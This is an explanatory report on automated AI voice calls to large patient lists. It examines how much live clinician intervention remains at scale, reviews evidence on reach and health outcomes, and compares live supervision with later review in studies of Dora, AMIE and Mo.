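# Automated calls to many patients at once: how much live clinician intervention to keep

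## Where can a clinician step in when software calls a list of patients?

An automated patient call is a telephone call in which software, rather than staff, speaks with the patient. The oldest systems play a recorded reminder and wait for the patient to press a key. Newer ones use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, along with software that converts speech to text and back. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) calls these newer systems generative AI voice agents. Unlike a traditional chatbot, which follows a fixed sequence of questions, a voice agent composes new sentences in response to the patient's last answer. Their uses include billing questions, appointment reminders, daily checks on people with chronic illness, and symptom triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care.

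Some of these systems answer calls from patients. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending a voice agent to all eight of its sites after a pilot cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). Other systems call patients. In a calling programme, a hospital gives the software a list of patients and one purpose, such as checking on everyone who had cataract surgery last month, and the software works through the list. The hospital sets the pace of these calls, rather than the patients, and Mahajan and Powell (2025) note in *Transforming healthcare delivery with conversational AI platforms* that voice agents could talk with more patients at once than a time-pressed human could.

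A nurse can listen to one automated call and break in if it goes wrong, but nobody can do that for hundreds of calls at once. How much control the nurse keeps at that scale depends on which intervention rights remain. An intervention right is a clinician's authority to change or stop what the system does, together with the information, time and technical means to use that authority.

### The running example

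Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients to call and about 46% of them answer, which makes 4,600 connected calls. A call counts as connected if a person picks up, even if the conversation ends early. Each conversation lasts four minutes, and the software keeps 500 in progress at once. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammogram-results programme with a similar answer rate and call length at WellSpan Health, a US health system. The figure of 500 is an assumption. A hospital could choose 20, or 2,000 if its supplier had the capacity.

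The number of conversations in progress equals the number that start each minute multiplied by their length in minutes. With 500 in progress and each lasting 4 minutes, 125 start every minute (500 ÷ 4), and another 125 finish while the total holds steady. If 46% of people pick up, the system has to dial about 272 numbers a minute to get 125 answers. At that rate it gets through all 4,600 conversations in roughly 37 minutes.

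Real programmes are slower, because they keep to calling hours and try again when nobody answers. In CHAT-AF-S, a Sydney trial of automated calls for people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), the system makes three attempts, 24 hours apart, and then sends a text message, according to the protocol by Laranjo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Conversational artificial intelligence HeAlth supporT in Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management (CHAT-AF-S)*. Still, the first round of calls to everyone on a list could be about as fast as calculated.

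### From the list to the follow-up

A clinician can first step in by approving the list of patients. Some programmes put much more work into the list than others. For Dora, a voice assistant that the British company Ufonia makes for cataract follow-up, the department "simply lists patients for a Dora call", according to *Investigating the Impact of Automation on the Health Care Workforce*. The CHAT-AF-S team screens each person and excludes people without competent English or with a condition, such as uncorrected hearing loss, that could interfere with the study. With 10,000 names, a clinician will in practice approve the selection criteria and check a sample. Even a careful check of the names may not catch every mistake made before the call, because in the design that Adams and colleagues describe, a language model also summarises each patient's record and works out the tasks for that call.

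Next, a clinician can approve the script, though how much of the call this covers depends on the software. In Dora's current English-language calls for the National Health Service (NHS), a rule-based program asks about a fixed set of symptoms: redness, pain, visual problems, flashing lights and floaters. A clinician who approves that script approves nearly everything the patient will hear. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a forthcoming trial in ten languages at Moorfields Eye Hospital, which will use a language model for the conversation and keep the fixed rules for triage. A clinician can approve that system's questions, limits and a batch of test calls, but not its exact wording, which the model generates during each call. Mukherjee and colleagues, who work at the voice-agent company Hippocratic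 AI, acknowledge that in live calls scripted questions can be reordered, spread over several turns or omitted.

Once dialling begins, somebody should be able to pause it. Sarvam AI's *Campaign lifecycle*, which covers a calling platform, and Yeastar's *Manage Outbound Campaigns*, a manual for an ordinary business telephone system, both describe a pause that stops new calls but lets those in progress finish. On Sarvam AI's platform, someone must also pause the campaign before changing the agent. Neither is a clinical product, and a hospital's supplier may handle pausing differently. But if the example hospital had this kind of pause and found a wrong instruction in its script, pausing would spare the patients still waiting for a call, while the 500 already talking would hear the rest of the conversation, including the wrong instruction.

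When someone picks up, the software greets them and checks that it has reached the right person. The Turkish-speaking Londoners whom Sevgi and colleagues consulted also wanted advance notice of the call and a way to verify the caller. Once the call begins, a clinician can supervise it live, which at its mildest means listening to the conversation as it happens, with the ability to interrupt.

A clinician who reads a live transcript instead of listening to the call sees the speech recogniser's version of what the patient said. Recognisers are known to have trouble with short answers, and can turn "no" into "now" or "five" into "fine". At Hippocratic AI, a second check on one-word replies cut their error rate from 2.4% to 0.2%. A nurse who reads "now" on a screen would need to hear the audio to know that the patient said "no". Software can also get the timing wrong. Adams and colleagues describe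 agents that cut in because they misjudge when a patient has finished speaking. The CHAT-AF-S system rephrases a question when recognition fails and moves on after two attempts. It does not let patients speak over a prompt, so a person with something urgent to say has to wait for the prompt to end.

In Polaris, Hippocratic AI's system, a core language model talks with the patient while more than thirty specialised models check medicines, laboratory values, whether to escalate and so on. (The company calls these "supervisor models", but they are all software.) The designers aim for the system to start speaking within about a second of the patient's last word, which is too little time for a clinician to read and approve a sentence. Clinicians therefore have to approve wording before the call, and during it they can interrupt or take over.

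UltraCart's *AI supervisor*, a manual for retail software that handles incoming calls, describes working controls. A supervisor sees every live call as a card in a grid, with the latest line of the transcript and a rough warning signal. The supervisor can read along, listen silently, send the model a private instruction that may shape its next sentence, or take over the call, either at once or after the software has told the customer. A supervisor who is already on a call cannot listen to another. With a grid of 500 calls, a nurse could open any conversation but listen to only one at a time. Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* describes software that monitors the conversations and passes some to human supervisors.

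The software can also escalate a call or case, which means passing it to a human at once or for review within a set time. If the patient reaches a human during the call, the escalation is an immediate transfer. In August 2025, Polaris escalated 0.77% of connected calls, 0.26% by immediate transfer and the rest for review within 24 hours. At those rates, the example list would produce about 35 escalations, including 12 immediate transfers that would each need a nurse who is free at that moment. In CHAT-AF-S, a health counsellor calls the patient back within two days of an alert.

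Clinicians can set the criteria for escalation in advance, but the system may not recognise every case that meets them. Mahajan and Powell warn that agents may fail to identify high-risk situations or delay the transfer to a human. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that automated systems will hand over unusual cases as a common mistake. A system can register high uncertainty and still carry on unless someone has built in a rule for deferring to a human.

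After the call, the software writes a record that a clinician can correct. It matters a great deal whether this delayed review happens before or after the result takes effect. Dora's fixed rules produce a report marked Pass or Fail, and the next steps are left to a clinician, who can still catch an error in the report before acting on it. In scheduling calls, the patient hears the result before the review. In Hippocratic AI's audits of these calls, 0.13% ended with the patient believing in a booking that did not exist, even after checks during the call. Further checks caught these errors within minutes, soon enough for staff to ring back.

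The last way a clinician can step in is to call the patient back. A single mistake takes one call to correct, but if the script was faulty, the hospital has to call back every patient who heard it. It can do that only if it logged which patients heard which version.

### What each power needs

To use any of the eight powers, a clinician needs information about what is happening, time to act on it, authority to act, and a control that works. The table shows what form these four conditions take for each power.

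| Power | Whom it reaches | What the clinician needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the list | Everyone on it | Selection criteria and sample records before dialling; authority to remove names |
| Approve a message | Everyone who will hear it | The script or instructions, test calls, and authority to reject them |
| Listen | One patient | Live audio and no other call in hand |
| Interrupt | One patient | A reason to choose this call, and a channel into it before it ends |
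| Take over | One patient | The patient's record, a transfer that works, and time for the rest of the conversation |
| Correct afterwards | One patient or a batch | A recording or transcript, while the result is still reversible |
| Pause all dialling | Everyone not yet called | Signs of a shared fault, authority to halt, and a control within reach |
| Recall patients | Everyone already reached | A log of who heard what, and staff to make the calls |

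These conditions are similar to those in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which argues that oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). For telephone calls, it helps to split causal power into authority and a working control, since a nurse can have either one without the other. Time should be a separate condition when the whole conversation lasts four minutes, and the EDPS likewise asks organisations to give reviewers enough time.

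Staff can keep a formal right to intervene even when any of these conditions is missing. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS, which recounts the case, describes people in this position as "formally involved but functionally unable" to monitor the system. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare data to recover overpayments, staff had the power and understanding to stop a wrong debt notice, but management rewarded volume, and many processed the notices without proper review.

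The same thing can happen on the example list without bad management. The hospital's policy may state that a nurse can interrupt any call. One nurse on duty, listening to whole conversations, would hear about nine of the 4,600 before the list was finished. The nurse would still be allowed to interrupt every call, but for nearly all of them would lack the information and time to do so.

Better design can fix some of this. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight, override commands within easy reach, and "stop-the-line" authority to halt an entire system without fear of reprisal. The checklist also warns against relying too heavily on human overseers, because a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm has a design fault and should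 be fixed before it goes into service.

### In the loop, on the loop, automated

People often describe these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to "the loop", and they use the words loosely. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, a paper from the University of California San Diego, give definitions that suit patient calls:

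- **Human-in-the-loop:** a member of staff reviews the AI's output and determines whether and how to use it.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the AI tool acts without prior review, and staff oversee it asynchronously, looking at escalated cases and at selected actions shortly after they occur.
- **Automated:** the tool performs tasks at scale and passes exceptions to humans through established escalation pathways, with criteria that the health system should settle beforehand, perhaps during a period on the loop.

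Poursoltan and colleagues give routine patient outreach as an example under both of the last two headings. The difference between the two is largely whether the escalation pathway has already proved reliable. The order of the list is not a ranking. They write that "greater automation is not inherently the preferred endpoint", and that human-in-the-loop may remain the right long-term choice for many applications.

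Live supervision does not fit neatly into any of the three configurations. A nurse who listens to a call and can interrupt is not in the loop, because the patient hears the software's sentence before the nurse has reviewed it. But following a call in real time is considerably more than asynchronous oversight. A single programme can also mix configurations. Dora talks to the patient with no clinician present, but a clinician decides what happens after it returns a Pass or Fail. It is more useful to ask whether a human is in the loop for each output (the sentence, the booking, the triage result) than for the programme as a whole.

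By running more calls at once, a hospital can reach more patients with the same staff and learn sooner which of them are unwell. But clinicians then have less chance to intervene during any one call, and an error in the list or script can reach more people before anyone stops the dialling.

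## What is gained by calling many patients at once?

The example hospital's software can start 125 conversations a minute. That speed directly increases only the number of calls placed. Its effect on how many patients are reached, how many conversations are completed, and how many health outcomes improve depends on who is on the list, why the hospital is calling, and what would have happened to those patients without the calls.

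### From dialled numbers to finished conversations

WellSpan launched Hippocratic AI's voice agent, Ana, in September 2024 to improve access to care and health screening, according to WellSpan Health's *WellSpan one of the first to launch Hippocratic AI's Generative AI* (2024). Mukherjee and colleagues report that Ana had held nearly 2 million conversations with patients by September 2025. They take their figures from a manuscript that Kandrysawtz and colleagues submitted to the journal *NEJM Catalyst*, so this account of the programme is the vendor's.

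The 2 million total includes both calls that WellSpan placed and calls that patients made, but the staffing figure comes from the patients' calls. Ana averages 850 hours of talk a week in WellSpan's primary care call centres, which Mukherjee and colleagues equate with 28 full-time specialists (about 30 hours of talk each). Before Ana, these centres were understaffed and covered half of WellSpan's primary care practices. They now cover all of them, and Ana manages more than half of the appointments booked by phone. This is a substantial gain for people who used to wait on hold, but it is weak evidence about calling programmes, because a patient who rings for an appointment has already picked up the phone and wants to talk.

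WellSpan's call volume has since grown to more than 160,000 calls and 7,000 hours a month, or roughly 2.6 minutes a call, according to Fierce Healthcare's *WellSpan Health, Hippocratic AI ink ‘multi-year’ partnership*. WellSpan also plans to use Ana to follow up with patients after discharge and check in on those with chronic disease, starting with patients who missed an imaging appointment.

WellSpan had 11,000 patients to notify of normal mammogram results. Ana connected with 5,019 of them (45.6%) and completed the conversation with 2,734 (24.9%). Nearly half of the patients who picked up left the call before the end. At the same rate, the example hospital would finish about 2,500 of its 4,600 connected calls.

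Signing up in advance did not make people much more likely to finish. In a WellSpan pilot of colonoscopy preparation, 1,627 patients opted in to a series of coaching calls, and 30.8% completed full conversations. Only 460 people rated how likely they were to recommend the service, giving it an average of 8.65 out of 10. That is close to the number who completed a conversation, about 500, so the score probably reflects very little of what the other 1,100 thought.

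Other hospitals have done much better. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted System in Postoperative Follow-up of Orthopedic Patients* (Bian, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) compared 270 patients whom software called after surgery at a Beijing hospital with 2,656 whom staff had called during the previous year. The software reached 92.2% of its patients and the staff reached 93.3% of theirs. The patients had recently had surgery at the hospital that called them, and the automated conversation averaged under 90 seconds and consisted largely of satisfaction questions. The near-identical rates suggest that in Beijing, whom the hospital called and why mattered more than whether a human was calling.

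Human callers can also fail to get through. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* (Du, Anada and colleagues, 2026) studied nurses in British Columbia who called high-risk patients about 48 hours after they left hospital. The nurses completed calls with 1,752 of 3,911 patients and could not reach the rest directly.

| Programme | Caller | Patients on the list | Reached | Completed |
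|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mammogram results (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Software | 11,000 | 45.6% | 24.9% |
| Colonoscopy coaching (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Software | 1,627 | Not reported | 30.8% |
| After orthopaedic surgery (Bian and colleagues) | Software | 270 | 92.2% | 85.6% |
| After orthopaedic surgery (Bian and colleagues) | Staff | 2,656 | 93.3% | 86.6% |
| After hospital discharge (Du and colleagues) | Nurses | 3,911 | 44.8% | 44.8% |

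All percentages in the table are shares of the whole list. They are only roughly comparable, because completing a survey about ward cleanliness requires much less of a patient than completing a review of medicines.

Another problem with repeated calls is that patients lose interest. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports on CHAT-AF, an earlier trial by the Sydney group behind CHAT-AF-S. The researchers planned seven automated contacts with each patient over six months, and counted a contact as completed if the patient answered at least half of the questions. Patients completed 75.6% of the first contacts and 47.4% of the last. Partway through, another company bought the technology supplier, and the researchers had to replace the calls with online surveys. Patients completed 66.9% of the contacts made by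 phone and 52.8% of those made only by survey. Trivedi and colleagues think the appeal of a human-like conversation may explain the gap. Another possible explanation is that more of the surveys came late in the programme, when patients were losing interest anyway.

An introductory call may make patients more likely to complete later calls. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a remote service that monitored the blood pressure of 5,590 older adults with kidney disease in 18 US states. After a single automated welcome call, the share of calls that patients completed rose from 46.2% to 62.4%, and the share in which the system verified the patient's identity rose from 11.9% to 30.5%.

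### Who is not reached

Software can, at very little cost, call back patients who did not answer, including in the evening, when a clinic's nurses have gone home. This helps reach people who were busy but does much less for those who do not trust the call. One of the Turkish-speaking Londoners whom Sevgi and colleagues consulted usually hangs up when a machine calls in English, and the group was wary of scams.

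It can also help that the software speaks more than one language. *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities in Colorectal Cancer* (Bhimani, Baker and colleagues, 2025) analysed WellSpan's calls to 1,878 people due for colorectal cancer screening in one week of September 2024. None of them had an active account on WellSpan's website, so email was unlikely to reach them. Ana, the AI agent, spoke Spanish or English, explained the screening and offered to send a home stool test. Among Spanish speakers, 18.2% (94 of 517) agreed to receive a test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers (97 of 1,361).

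Part of that difference arose because Spanish speakers were more likely to answer. Ana connected with 69.6% of them and 53.0% of the English speakers. Among people who answered, about 26% of Spanish speakers and 13% of English speakers opted in, so the ratio falls from 2.6 to a little under 2. Bhimani and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, location and call length and still found that Spanish speakers had about twice the odds of opting in. Adjusting for call length is problematic because people who opt in stay on the line longer to arrange delivery.

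The study has no comparison group of Spanish speakers who got a call from a person, a letter or nothing, so it cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of finally hearing from the hospital in Spanish. Bhimani and colleagues, several of whom work for Hippocratic AI, suggest that this group may have been especially receptive to personal outreach. They also have no data on how many people returned the test. The study does establish that 191 people whom WellSpan had struggled to contact asked for a screening test within about a week, and that software that speaks patients' own language need not serve them worse than other patients.

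Research on these calls may miss the patients who are hardest to reach. CHAT-AF enrolled only English speakers with a mobile phone. Their average age was about 64, compared with about 75 for Australians with atrial fibrillation. Du and colleagues found that the patients their nurses reached had similar recorded characteristics to those they missed, but the researchers warn that people with limited English, low incomes or no reliable phone risk being excluded.

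How much a missed call matters depends on its purpose. A patient who misses a call about a normal mammogram result loses little if the result also arrives by letter, but one who doesn't pick up three days after surgery may be too ill to answer. A hospital that reports only completed conversations would leave both patients out of its report.

### Do the calls improve health?

CHAT-AF is the most direct test, and it found no significant benefit. Trivedi and colleagues randomly assigned 82 patients to the automated programme and 21 to usual care. The primary outcome was a 0–100 score of how atrial fibrillation affects quality of life, where higher is better. After six months, patients in the programme scored 2.08 points higher (95% confidence interval −7.79 to 11.96). The groups also did not differ significantly in medication adherence, emergency visits or hospital admissions.

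This does not show that the calls are useless. The researchers planned to recruit 385 patients, enough to detect a difference of 7 points, but stopped at 103 when they lost their supplier. The confidence interval includes both a worthwhile benefit of 7 points and an equally large harm. Trivedi and colleagues point out that scores in the programme group rose from 69.9 to 79.9, a statistically significant improvement. However, scores in the small usual-care group also rose, from 70.3 to 74.9, and people who have just left hospital often get better without help. Patients described 88.4% of the completed contacts as useful, which is encouraging but does not show that their health improved.

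A larger trial had a positive result, although calls were only a small part of what it tested. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* (Ba, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) randomised 1,100 patients leaving a Beijing hospital to usual care or to a smartphone system. The system tracked their risk factors, compared them with guideline targets, and sent advice and reminders, some of them by automated voice call. Clinicians became involved only if a patient, prompted by the system, booked a consultation.

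After three months, average LDL cholesterol was 3.2 mg/dL lower in the system's group, less than half of the 7.7 mg/dL difference that Ba and colleagues had designed the trial to detect. Blood pressure was on target for 45% of this group and 35% of the controls, mostly because the controls' figure had fallen from 43% while the system's group had barely changed. Deaths, heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular readmissions were about equally common in the two groups (14 and 12 patients), though three months is a short time to see a change in these. The trial supports automated follow-up in general, but it cannot show how much the phone calls contributed.

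Automated calls can collect blood pressure readings from many patients, but collecting a reading does not lower blood pressure. HealthDay's *Voice based AI enables collection of BP measurements at home* describes a 2025 conference study by McKay Crowley, of the company Guidehealth, and colleagues. They contacted 2,000 patients with an "open gap", meaning that their medical records did not yet show controlled blood pressure. Through voice agents and other contact methods, they asked patients for a recent reading or had them take one during the call. A clinician reviewed the readings before they were submitted as evidence to close the gaps, which count towards the quality ratings of Medicare Advantage plans (private insurance, mostly for older Americans). The readings can show that a patient's blood pressure is well controlled or that the patient needs treatment. Mukherjee and colleagues credit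 the kidney patients' welcome calls with faster follow-up of abnormal values, but the figures they give are for engagement.

Studies of automated text messages show why results from weaker study designs need caution. In *Evaluation of an Automated Text Message–Based Program* (2022), Bressman, Long and colleagues studied patients whose primary care practice texted them automated check-ins after they left hospital. These patients' odds of using emergency or hospital care within 30 days were 41% lower than those of patients at another practice, and their odds of readmission were 55% lower, according to I.M. Matters' *Automated texting after hospital stay associated with fewer returns to hospital* (2022). Much the same team then ran a randomised trial in Philadelphia between March 2022 and January 2023, reported in *Automated Text Message-Based Program and Use of Acute Health Care Resources*.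 In this trial, the texts did not reduce emergency visits or readmissions, according to mHealthIntelligence's *Text-based virtual care program did not improve post-discharge outcomes*. Both groups also received standard follow-up care, according to *Understanding mHealth Engagement Among Patients With 30-Day Hospital Revisits*, so the trial tested whether adding texts improved on that care.

Patients may respond differently to a voice than to a text. But the first texting study was better controlled than anything WellSpan has reported for its calling programmes, and the study's large apparent benefit still did not hold up under randomisation. There is strong evidence that software can reach and talk with thousands of patients, but little evidence that those patients end up healthier.

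### A nurse's call or no call

The gain from a given number of automated calls can be large or small, depending on whether the patients on the list would otherwise get a call from a nurse or no call at all.

Nurses' calls can do some good. Du and colleagues compared 3,911 patients on the nurses' lists with 3,180 similar patients who got no call. Within seven days, 9.3% of the listed patients had visited an emergency department, compared with 11.9% of the others, or about one fewer patient for every 40 on the list. Readmissions did not fall significantly. In 40% of completed calls, the nurses found at least one gap, such as a patient who had misunderstood the discharge instructions. However, patients who completed the call did no better than patients on the list whom the nurses never reached. Du and colleagues suggest that the outreach may have improved discharge and follow-up more widely.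 Undetected differences between the groups are another possible explanation, because allocation depended on how many nurses were working that day.

Each morning a research assistant randomly chose up to 70 patients for the nurses to call, depending on how many calls they could manage, and put everyone else in the control group. An automated call would therefore have replaced a nurse's call for at most 70 patients a day, and the rest would otherwise have received no call. At 70 a day, the nurses would need 143 days to call the example hospital's 10,000 patients, which is far too long for a check due two days after discharge.

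Here is how the comparison changes the value of the example programme, based on completion rates from the table. The rates come from different hospitals and kinds of call, so the results are only illustrative.

- **If nurses would have called everyone,** they would have completed about 4,480 conversations at the British Columbian rate. The software completes about 2,490 at the mammogram rate. Patients lose some 2,000 conversations, and the hospital gains staff time. In Beijing, manual follow-up took 9.3 hours per 100 patients, which would make 930 hours for this list.
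- **If nurses could have called for only 20 working days,** they would have tried 1,400 patients and completed about 630 conversations. The software completes about four times as many.
- **If nobody would have called,** all 2,490 conversations are extra. The hospital saves no staff time, and it takes on new work whenever a call turns up a problem.

Bian and colleagues estimated that automated follow-up takes close to zero staff time. This estimate leaves out the time surgeons and nurses spend reading the reports and replying to patients, so the example hospital could save at most 930 hours at the Beijing rate.

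Cost models can hide the same issue. *Voice-based AI Agents* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the cost of human monitoring as *N* × *C*, where *N* is the number of patients and *C* is the cost per patient. Automated monitoring costs *F* + *N* × *V*, where *F* is the fixed cost of building and running the system and *V* is the small extra cost per patient. The software becomes cheaper once *N* exceeds *F* / (*C* − *V*). Because *V* is so low, the software is nearly always cheaper when the list of patients is long enough.

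But Wen and colleagues mainly argue that voice agents should serve people with mild conditions, for whom a nurse's time would be too expensive to justify. The hospital would not have spent *N* × *C* on those people, so calling them with software does not save that money. It spends an additional *F* + *N* × *V*, and the programme is worthwhile only if the calls improve health enough to justify the cost. Wen and colleagues' second formula, the extra cost divided by the extra years of healthy life, can handle this case, but it requires evidence on outcomes. Their pilot, with 33 patients who had inflammatory bowel disease, measured acceptance. It found that 70% were willing to have this kind of monitoring and 37% preferred it to traditional monitoring.

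Many real lists fall somewhere in between. At UC San Diego Health, nurses were supposed to call patients before a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, but struggled to complete the calls because patients were often unavailable during the day. A voice agent now calls these patients with instructions on bowel preparation, medicines and logistics, drawn from their records, and nurses follow up with those who need it. Shannon Brown, a nursing executive there, said that the share of no-shows and late cancellations fell quickly during a pilot of several weeks. UC San Diego Health gives no figures or comparison group for that fall, but it is plausible, since many of these patients had not been getting the nurse's call they were supposed to receive.

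The effect on clinical control also depends on what the software replaces. A nurse who makes the call is present throughout and can change course at any moment. A hospital that replaces this call with software gives up that right to intervene for every patient on the list, and may also lose information. In Beijing, medical questions made up 87% of the feedback that staff recorded and 10.7% of the feedback to the software. That was about 59 of 2,656 patients (2.2%) in the staff group and 3 of 270 (1.1%) in the software group. Three cases are too few to support a conclusion, and Bian and colleagues note that staff tended to write down only what they could not answer on the spot. They also suggest that patients may be more willing to raise a medical worry with a person.

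When nobody would otherwise have called the patients, the software doesn't replace a clinician, so it is easier to justify calling without someone listening to each call. But an automated call could still leave a patient worse off than no call if it wrongly reassures someone with a worrying symptom who might otherwise have phoned the hospital.

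## Does watching a conversation live protect patients better than reviewing it later?

Live supervision should prevent some harms that delayed review cannot, because a clinician who is listening can speak up if the software wrongly reassures a patient. If the clinician only reads the transcript the next morning, they have to call back, and by then the patient may have acted on what the software said.

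It is harder to say how many, because none of the four main studies of these arrangements compared one timing with another. In two, a doctor followed every conversation as it happened. In the third, doctors had 15 minutes to check each message, and in the fourth, they approved the results afterwards. The software and the patients also differed, and only one of the four studies used the telephone. But the studies show what doctors could do at each point, how often they did it, and some of what they missed.

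### An ophthalmologist on every call

In the telephone study, *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (2024), Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues tested Dora R1, an early version of the cataract follow-up assistant. They recruited 225 patients in London and Oxford between September 2021 and January 2022. Dora phoned patients about four weeks after surgery, asked about five symptoms, and recommended either discharge from the hospital's eye service or further review.

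One of two ophthalmologists listened to each call and could take it over. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *An evaluation of Ufonia's conversational agent Dora for cataract surgery follow-up* (2022), specifies that they could interrupt if Dora did not collect enough information. The ophthalmologist also had to stay attentive, because they judged every symptom and chose between discharge and review without seeing Dora's decisions, and their choice determined the patient's care. Whenever Dora recommended review, a clinician rang the patient back immediately.

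Dora completed 195 of the 202 calls in the analysis (96.5%) without help. Of the other seven, three broke off while Dora was checking the patient's identity, two during the symptom questions and two later. Dora flagged 94% of the patients the ophthalmologists wanted to review (its sensitivity) and cleared 86% of those they would have discharged (its specificity). It did worst on vision problems, with a sensitivity of 67%, which is a concern after eye surgery.

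In four cases Dora recommended discharge and the ophthalmologist did not. When a clinician called these patients back, none needed further review. So there is no sign that the listening ophthalmologists prevented a harmful discharge, although with only four disagreements there was little chance to see this happen.

The ophthalmologists also missed things. Of the 117 patients Dora recommended for discharge, 11 had an unexpected change in care, such as an extra eye drop or clinic visit. The ophthalmologists had recommended discharge for all 11. The researchers checked records up to three months after surgery, so some of these problems may have begun after the call, and others may have been undetectable by phone. Still, someone who listens in hears the same answers to the same questions as the software. The 94% figure measures how well Dora agreed with an ophthalmologist on the line, and an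 ophthalmologist who examined the eye might have disagreed with both.

Dora's recommendations were also cautious. Dora recommended discharge for only 117 patients, so about two in five went on to get a call from a clinician. Those calls probably protected patients more than the ability to interrupt did, and a hospital can offer them without anyone listening live.

The researchers assessed 1,426 people to find their 225 participants. They excluded people with other significant eye disease, hearing impairment, cognitive difficulties or limited English. Participants received Dora's call in addition to their usual care. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a 2026 review, concludes that the results justify further trials but do not establish that such calls can replace follow-up visits in general. Wanten (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a later Dutch version.

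### No stops in 100 conversations

AMIE is a chatbot that Google built on its Gemini models. Its task is riskier than Dora's because it interviews patients about a new complaint and then tells them what might be wrong. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred patients completed a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment.

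A physician watched each conversation through a video call on which the patient shared their screen. The physician's own camera and microphone were off. Seven physicians shared this work, and they had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- They had an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation with the AI was causing the patient significant distress.
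- They saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

When the chat ended, the physician rejoined the call to answer questions and correct any mistakes AMIE had made. Every patient could therefore talk to a doctor straight away, which a hospital could hardly offer to thousands of people.

The physicians never stopped a conversation, but three times they said something to the patient during the chat or at its end. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when to seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE's statement that the patient's surgery was still to come, when it had already happened. Someone reading the transcript the next day could have corrected the surgery error just as well, but the question about symptoms could not have waited if the patient had been having an emergency.

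Zero stops is a good result, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out a rare problem. Suppose each conversation has the same probability *p* of needing a stop, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no stops in 100 conversations is then (1 − *p*)^100. If *p* is 1%, this happens 37% of the time. If *p* is 2%, it happens 13% of the time. The chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.95%, and this value is the 95% upper bound. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of conversations.)

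The study is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 stops per 100 conversations, or about 136 among the example hospital's 4,600 connected calls. The true rate may well be far lower, but showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

The supervisors' three remarks may better indicate how much work a live listener would have. Their rate was 3% (three in 100), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. At that rate, 4,600 calls would produce about 138 remarks, but anything from under 30 to nearly 400 is plausible.

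These figures apply only to patients like those in Boston. Clinic staff had already determined that these patients did not need emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint, and participants needed a laptop or desktop computer. They also knew that a doctor was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues say may have affected their behavior. Nobody in the study went on to emergency care, so the study doesn't show how AMIE would have handled a real patient who needed it.

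Even with this screening, two of the 114 patients who began a session turned out to meet the exclusion criteria once they were talking to AMIE. One case involved pregnancy and the other mental health, and in both the reason for the visit in the chart did not match what the patient wanted to discuss. These two are not among the 100 conversations without a stop. A calling programme draws its list from the same kind of records, so some of its patients will also raise something the call was not designed to handle.

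The supervisors may have overlooked problems, but later ratings make this less likely. Three physicians who had not supervised the conversation rated each transcript. They rated nearly all of the transcripts favourably, and their few unfavourable ratings were for incomplete medical, family or medication histories.

### Fifteen minutes to check each message

Alan, a French health insurer, runs a chat service where members can put medical questions to doctors. In 2024 it added a chatbot called Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) examines three weeks of the chatbot's use. Most of the researchers worked for Alan.

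A general practitioner (GP) oversaw each conversation and had to rate every message from Mo within 15 minutes. The GP could stop Mo at any time, even while it was writing a reply, and Mo could not then rejoin. The GP could also hide a message from the patient, but then had to take over. After the exchange, the GP had to review all of it and check in with the patient personally.

Alan's system first set aside 640 of 1,566 conversations (41%) because they were about insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo to about half of the remaining patients, and 298 completed a conversation with it. The GPs rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages (3.6%) as poor and hid three. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages did no harm. The GPs found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation but did not consider any conversation dangerous overall. At that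 rate, about 15 of the example hospital's 4,600 calls would contain such inaccuracies, but an estimate based on a single case is very rough.

The GPs had 15 minutes to rate each of Mo's messages, but at the typical pace a whole conversation could finish in a little over five. Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, and Mo sent about four messages per completed conversation. The GPs may often have rated messages sooner than required, but patients could read each one as soon as Mo sent it, including the three that the GPs later hid.

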